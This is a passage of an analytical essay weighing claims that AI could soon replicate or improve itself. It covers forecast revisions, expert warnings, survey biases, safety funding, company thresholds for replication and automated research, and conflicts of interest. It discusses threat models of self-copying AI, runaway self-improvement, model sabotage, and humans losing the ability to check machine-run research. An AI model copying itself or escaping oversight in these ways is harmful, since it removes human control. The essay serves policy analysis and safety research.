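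In early 2026 the team that wrote the scenario graded its predictions for 2025. Measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the 30 months from publication to the autumn of 2027 would stretch to about 46 months and end in early 2029. These results are respectable for such a specific forecast, even allowing for self-grading. But for 2025 the scenario predicted ordinary developments, with companies spending more and coding agents improving, so the results could not test the runaway feedback it predicts for 2027.

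The AI Futures Project's dates have since moved later, then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Kokotajlo conceded, in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. The group's November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

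Forecasters should revise their estimates when evidence arrives, but when an estimate moves by years and then most of the way back within eleven months, no single version is a sound basis for planning. The latest version at least has a deadline little more than a year away, at the end of 2027.

### The warning of September 2026

In September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and the company staff signed in a personal capacity. The researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. They call the evidence preliminary and partly mixed. Diminishing returns, scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation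 and slow processes such as training runs could all prevent an explosion, though they say there is no direct evidence either way about the slow processes. They judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

They nevertheless warn that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". They argue that ordinary lawmaking would be too slow, so governments have to prepare before knowing whether they need to. The paper's first priority is for governments to find out how far companies have automated their research.

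The paper also includes a calculation relevant to AI Impacts' tenfold question. Chan and his co-authors estimate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 in the growth equation. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the last.

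A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because duplicated work should keep λ at or below one. If λ is 0.6 and its ratio to β stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. But the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden increase in labour when AI takes over. Including that increase would reduce both figures. Either would fit within AI Impacts' five years, although the survey question covers all technology and the calculation doesn't account for shortages of chips and data.

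News coverage was less cautious in places. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, whereas the paper uses "could". Later in the article, Olson does say that the outcome is far from certain.

The paper adds less evidence than its list of names suggests, because some of its authors also wrote sources that a reader may have already weighed. Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote one of the growth models it cites, and Clark co-wrote Anthropic's account of its own automation. The paper's new information is that senior people with access to unpublished models take the possibility seriously enough to sign. HotNews reported in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* that Yann LeCun, who is often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, took no part. Neither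 his absence nor their signatures show what share of the field agrees.

### Who answers, and what they have read

Survey results depend heavily on who is surveyed. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median estimate was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, while only 29 came from a list of the field's most cited authors. The conference groups expected high-level machine intelligence soonest, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

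AI Impacts surveys a broader group, but its team thinks the 2024 edition probably underrepresents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on. That matters because opinion seems to vary with employer. For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Company researchers see models before anyone else, but they also have a stake in rapid progress, and people who doubted it might have chosen to work elsewhere.

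Low response rates can cause large errors. In the 2024 edition, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to the worst outcomes. If only 30 per cent of the people who ignored the invitation would have said the same, the true share among those invited would be about 32 per cent. Statisticians cannot easily correct for this. Pew Research Center (2025) left the answers of its 1,013 AI experts unweighted because nobody has reliable data on who the experts are.

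Small polls can also be hard to interpret. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and that 26.2 per cent said recursive self-improvement already exists. The poll described it as a process that needs little human intervention, but some respondents may have had ordinary feedback in mind. About 6 per cent said superintelligence already exists, which suggests that a few used words loosely or did not read carefully.

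Even a perfect sample of forecasters would not give independent judgments, because forecasters can react to the same evidence. Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines within weeks of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but asked why people had needed METR to confirm what the companies were already saying. He put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worried that others were treating a possibility as the baseline.

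Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence when they rely on the same sources, and an experiment on language models is an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 3,220 valid answers to AI Impacts' extinction question, collected from many developers' models. The overall figure of 10% matches the human median in the 2024 survey. But the models were trained on overlapping collections of text, which probably included the surveys and the arguments behind them, so their answers amount to far fewer than 3,220 independent judgements. Human experts draw on more varied experience, but when five forecasters move their dates after reading the same METR report, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

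## How the claims shape research agendas and funding

When forecasters expect dangerous AI sooner, funders spend more and do so faster. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of those grants gives two reasons for the increase. One is that many experts now think AI could transform society within a few years. The other is that new donors may soon arrive, and organizations need time to grow before they can use the money well.

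The funding totals cover technical research, security and the training of newcomers. Much of that work would help against several AI risks, so the totals don't show how much money was given specifically because of fears that AI could copy or improve itself.

### Grants and government budgets

Short timelines have also changed how Coefficient chooses projects. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff also closed an open call for proposals so they could look for people to fill gaps they had identified. These changes make sense if time is short, but they mean the funder's staff choose more of the research questions and fewer people check each choice.

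The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders that together gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of its figures are guesses, and it may count some money twice. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the total in both years. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026.

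Governments spend less. Britain's science and technology department planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years to maintain its existing work (DSIT, 2025). Even so, Mint's *AI oversight* calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind and says its American counterpart gets $10 million a year.

On 24 October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies had shut down websites two days earlier, after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The pledge also followed months of security incidents during AI testing. The prediction of runaway AI was already well known when DSIT planned a flat budget in 2025, so the incidents probably did more than the prediction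 to bring in the new money.

All of this is small compared with total spending on AI research. Estimates of that total are rough, but *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) gives a projection of $250 billion for 2025, based on data from firms that track investment. The eleven funders gave about $1 for every $450 of that, though their total leaves out the AI companies' own safety teams. The British figures are easier to compare. The country's main research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The government originally planned to give the institute 15p for every pound of that commitment.

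### Investing in self-improvement

People who expect AI to improve itself can also invest in companies trying to make it happen. Recursive Superintelligence launched in May 2026 with $650 million from backers including Alphabet's investment fund GV and the chip maker Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) reports that the deal valued the company at $4.65 billion. Two months later the company signed a $410 million agreement for computing power, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026).

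The Information also mentions Inherent, another company pursuing self-improvement, which raised $50 million, and Ricursive, which raised $300 million for AI tools that design chips. Together, the three start-ups raised $1 billion, nearly twice what the eleven safety funders gave in all of 2025.

The size of these investments is weak evidence that an intelligence explosion is near. An investor who saw only a one in 215 chance of Recursive becoming worth $1 trillion could still justify its valuation. The company might also repay its backers by selling ordinary automated research. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* makes the fairly modest case that current training methods need a complement, although it also promises "endless scientific discovery". Grants for AI safety are equally weak evidence of danger, since a funder may reasonably pay to guard against something it thinks is unlikely.

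### How replication became a trigger and then stopped being one

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed to strengthening its safeguards if a model could help people cause a catastrophe or could replicate in the laboratory. A model would meet the replication threshold if it had a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks needed to gather resources and survive by itself. Anthropic promised to pause further scaling or delay a model's release if the model reached this threshold before the safeguards were ready. It developed the tests with advice from ARC Evals, a group that specialized in testing for replication and later became METR.

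A policy like this creates work for testers whatever they find. If a model fails a test, they have to test its successor, and if it passes, critics ask for more realistic conditions, as they did after the tests by Palisade and Anthropic. Other sciences grow in the same way, so this growth is not a sign of bad faith. It would be more worrying if policy continued to reflect a fear regardless of what the tests found.

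In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating replication ability as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had come to believe that replication ability, at the levels it had first considered, didn't call for those safeguards. By October 2024, according to Anthropic's (2026) online version history, testers had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with an evaluation based on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In February 2026 Anthropic removed replication from the thresholds altogether.

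In the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic complained that the company had downgraded the trigger without explaining why or committing to any particular action at the checkpoint. The complaint is largely fair, because the changelog states a new belief without evidence. Even if a model that passes half of the tasks would rarely succeed at the whole task of replicating, that was no reason to abandon the 2023 threshold, which Anthropic had designed to catch "early signs".

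The change may have made little practical difference, since Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards anyway in May 2025 over the risk that a model could help someone make weapons. But it shows a weakness of voluntary triggers: the company that would bear the cost of the safeguards can rewrite the rule that requires them.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework divides risks into tracked categories, where a dangerous result can hold up a release, and research categories, which OpenAI studies but doesn't consider ready to be used that way. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI moved replication from the tracked categories to the research categories. Self-improvement remained a tracked category.

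### The trigger for self-improvement

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in the same 2024 revision that downgraded replication. It has found this threshold hard to define as well. Under the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. It is also met if progress is twice as fast as before, AI is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend points to further acceleration.

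METR's October estimate for Anthropic is almost exactly at that threshold, with plausible values on both sides, so whether Anthropic has crossed it could depend on how someone analyses the scores.

The July revision also states that steady progress doesn't count, even if AI is all that keeps it from slowing. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it steady, then AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, yet the threshold isn't met. That is reasonable for a rule meant to detect runaway growth, but it could miss a laboratory that had handed most of its research to machines without speeding up. People there might already have trouble checking the machines' work.

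Uncertainty about an earlier version of the threshold had already led Anthropic to commit to a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Red lines and the European code

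While the companies were relaxing their rules on replication, some scientists were asking governments for a ban. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Yao and others signed a statement saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication as an example of what to prohibit.

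A red line against AI self-replication is easy to understand but harder to apply, because it could forbid either the ability to replicate or only unapproved copying. The systems that the Fudan team said had crossed the line copied themselves on the researchers' orders, so they crossed it only if it forbids the ability. A ban on the ability would also cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which no government could recall.

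Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess several serious risks, including loss of control, and to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. The code lists self-replication, self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the abilities that can contribute to such risks. It is mostly process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense, because it requires companies to investigate but does not ban models that can copy themselves.

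| Date | Document | Self-replication | Automated AI research or self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Triggers stronger safeguards | No threshold |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement | Unacceptable without human approval and help | Unacceptable without human approval and help |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's second policy | Checkpoint for more testing | Triggers stronger safeguards |
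| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework | Research category | Tracked category |
| July 2025 | European code of practice | Developers consider it when they assess risks | Developers consider it when they assess risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's third policy | Not among the thresholds | Threshold remains |

The companies' choice makes some sense, because a company can monitor and limit AI research on its own computers, but holding back its own model doesn't prevent somebody else's open-weight model from replicating. This is a good reason to expect less from company policies on replication, and a reason for governments to pay more attention to it.

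### Whether the claims distract from present harms

El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, argues that talk of superintelligence diverts money and policymakers' time from harms that people can already observe, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He also argues that such talk lets those companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

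Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in experiments published in 2025. They showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, while others described immediate harms or benefits. The warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

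This is good evidence against the idea that one worry simply pushes another out of people's minds. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a parliamentary committee's time and a ministry's budget are fixed. Reading a few headlines is also very different from seeing years of news coverage.

The available funding figures don't settle the matter either. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving rose by more than half in 2025 and that it is expanding its grants for global health and farm animals in 2026. So its spending on AI safety has not simply come out of its other causes, but those causes are not the present harms of AI. A proper test would compare what the same funders and ministries spent on bias, surveillance and job losses before and after 2023, when warnings of extinction became front-page news, but El Louadi gives no such figures.

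In Britain, fear of advanced AI has led to some funding for a problem that already exists and would need fixing even if no AI ever copied itself. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the October package includes £70 million for a centre that will look for security flaws in critical infrastructure.

El Louadi's case that the catastrophe claims lack support has its own weaknesses. He argues that AI research shows diminishing returns because spending rose nearly fivefold between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink once models get most of the answers right. He also treats sixty years without an intelligence explosion as strong evidence against one. I. J. Good predicted an explosion only after machines could design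 better machines, which they could not do for most of those years.

His table of risks classes job losses as observed, but his figure of 300 million jobs "at risk" is a forecast. His concern about the concentration of power is better supported, and it matters even if AI never improves itself. Some policies would address worries about both monopoly and runaway research, such as a rule that made companies report how much computing power they use and for what.

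### Who gains from which answer

Some circumstantial evidence supports the accusation that AI companies profit from fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, points out that Anthropic published its June warning a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, when investors valued it at $965 billion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wanted rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this.

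Companies also gain from reassurance, because they can release models sooner if officials think them safe. A critic can say that Anthropic is advertising its product when it warns about self-improvement, or clearing the way for sales when it drops replication from its thresholds. Both accusations may be true, but because a commercial motive could explain either action, it can't be used to judge whether the warning was accurate. Even if the June post was marketing, an auditor could check its figure for Claude's share of the company's new code.

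Safety organizations benefit from alarm too. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the habits by which the AI safety community decides what counts as knowledge. They argued that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another. For example, a student could read about AI catastrophe on a forum, get career advice from someone who believes in it, enter a contest that believers judge, and then do research that believers fund.

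This explains how an idea could spread further than its evidence justifies, but it doesn't show whether the idea is false. Researchers in any small field share funders and conferences. Checking whether people in the community publish results that disappoint their funders is more informative. Several of the calculations about acceleration depend on an index from Epoch AI, which is receiving $68 million over three years from Coefficient. Epoch has nevertheless published a test in which leading AI agents got little of the benefit of a human-designed training technique, and an argument that limits on parallel research could delay an intelligence explosion. These are only two examples, and nobody has counted how often grant holders leave such findings unpublished.

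Investors in self-improving AI gain if other people believe that it is close and that its makers can control it. Critics have interests too. Barnett and his co-founders run a company that automates jobs, and scholars who study present harms compete with safety researchers for the same officials' attention. Since everyone has a stake in some answer, having one is a reason to check a person's evidence but never enough reason to reject it.

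### Funding research without knowing the answer

Funders can support some work without first deciding whether the catastrophe claims are true, because it is useful either way. For example, manufacturers that stop shipping TV boxes with open ports will hinder ordinary botnets now and self-copying AI if it ever spreads. Funders can handle uncertainty about timing in the same way. Most of Coefficient's AI teams choose work that would be useful on a range of timelines, and one team plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years.

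Other work is worth paying for because it could show that a fear is mistaken. Suppose a programme to contain AI copies would cost £50 million and prevent £200 million of damage if such copies can sustain themselves. A funder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they can. The expected benefit is £40 million, so the programme isn't worth its cost.

A perfectly reliable £1 million test would change the decision. One time in five the result would be positive, and the funder would go ahead for a net gain of £150 million. The rest of the time the funder would avoid wasting £50 million. The average gain is £30 million before the cost of the test. If the test wrongly gives a positive or negative result 10 per cent of the time, the average gain falls to £23 million, still far more than the test costs. But a test that would come out positive whether or not copies can sustain themselves is worth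 nothing to this funder, even if the result sounds alarming.

Funders can also decide in advance what evidence they would need before spending more. One might set aside £20 million for containment and spend it only if an outside laboratory measured a reproduction number above one on a closed network where people removed copies at a realistic rate. If two successive generations of open-weight models stayed below 0.5, the money would go to another cause. The history of Anthropic's replication trigger suggests that someone other than the funder or the developer should take the measurement, and that neither of those two should be able to change the threshold alone.

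Adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together, would make it harder for the losing side to dismiss the result. Kurtzer and Anthropic's researchers could agree on the devices, their security settings and the meaning of "self-replication" before testing. The study could end their argument over whether a small model can copy itself onto a TV box. But funders shouldn't expect it to settle the larger dispute, which the Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected to continue even after much stronger evidence.

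Repeating existing experiments is probably underfunded, because funders and journals tend to prefer new findings. Air and colleagues have published their code, prompts and records of their runs, and their most successful open-weight model needed only one data-centre chip, so another team could run the same experiment against better-defended machines. One per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 would provide $10 million for such work, about as much as the American testing agency receives in a year.
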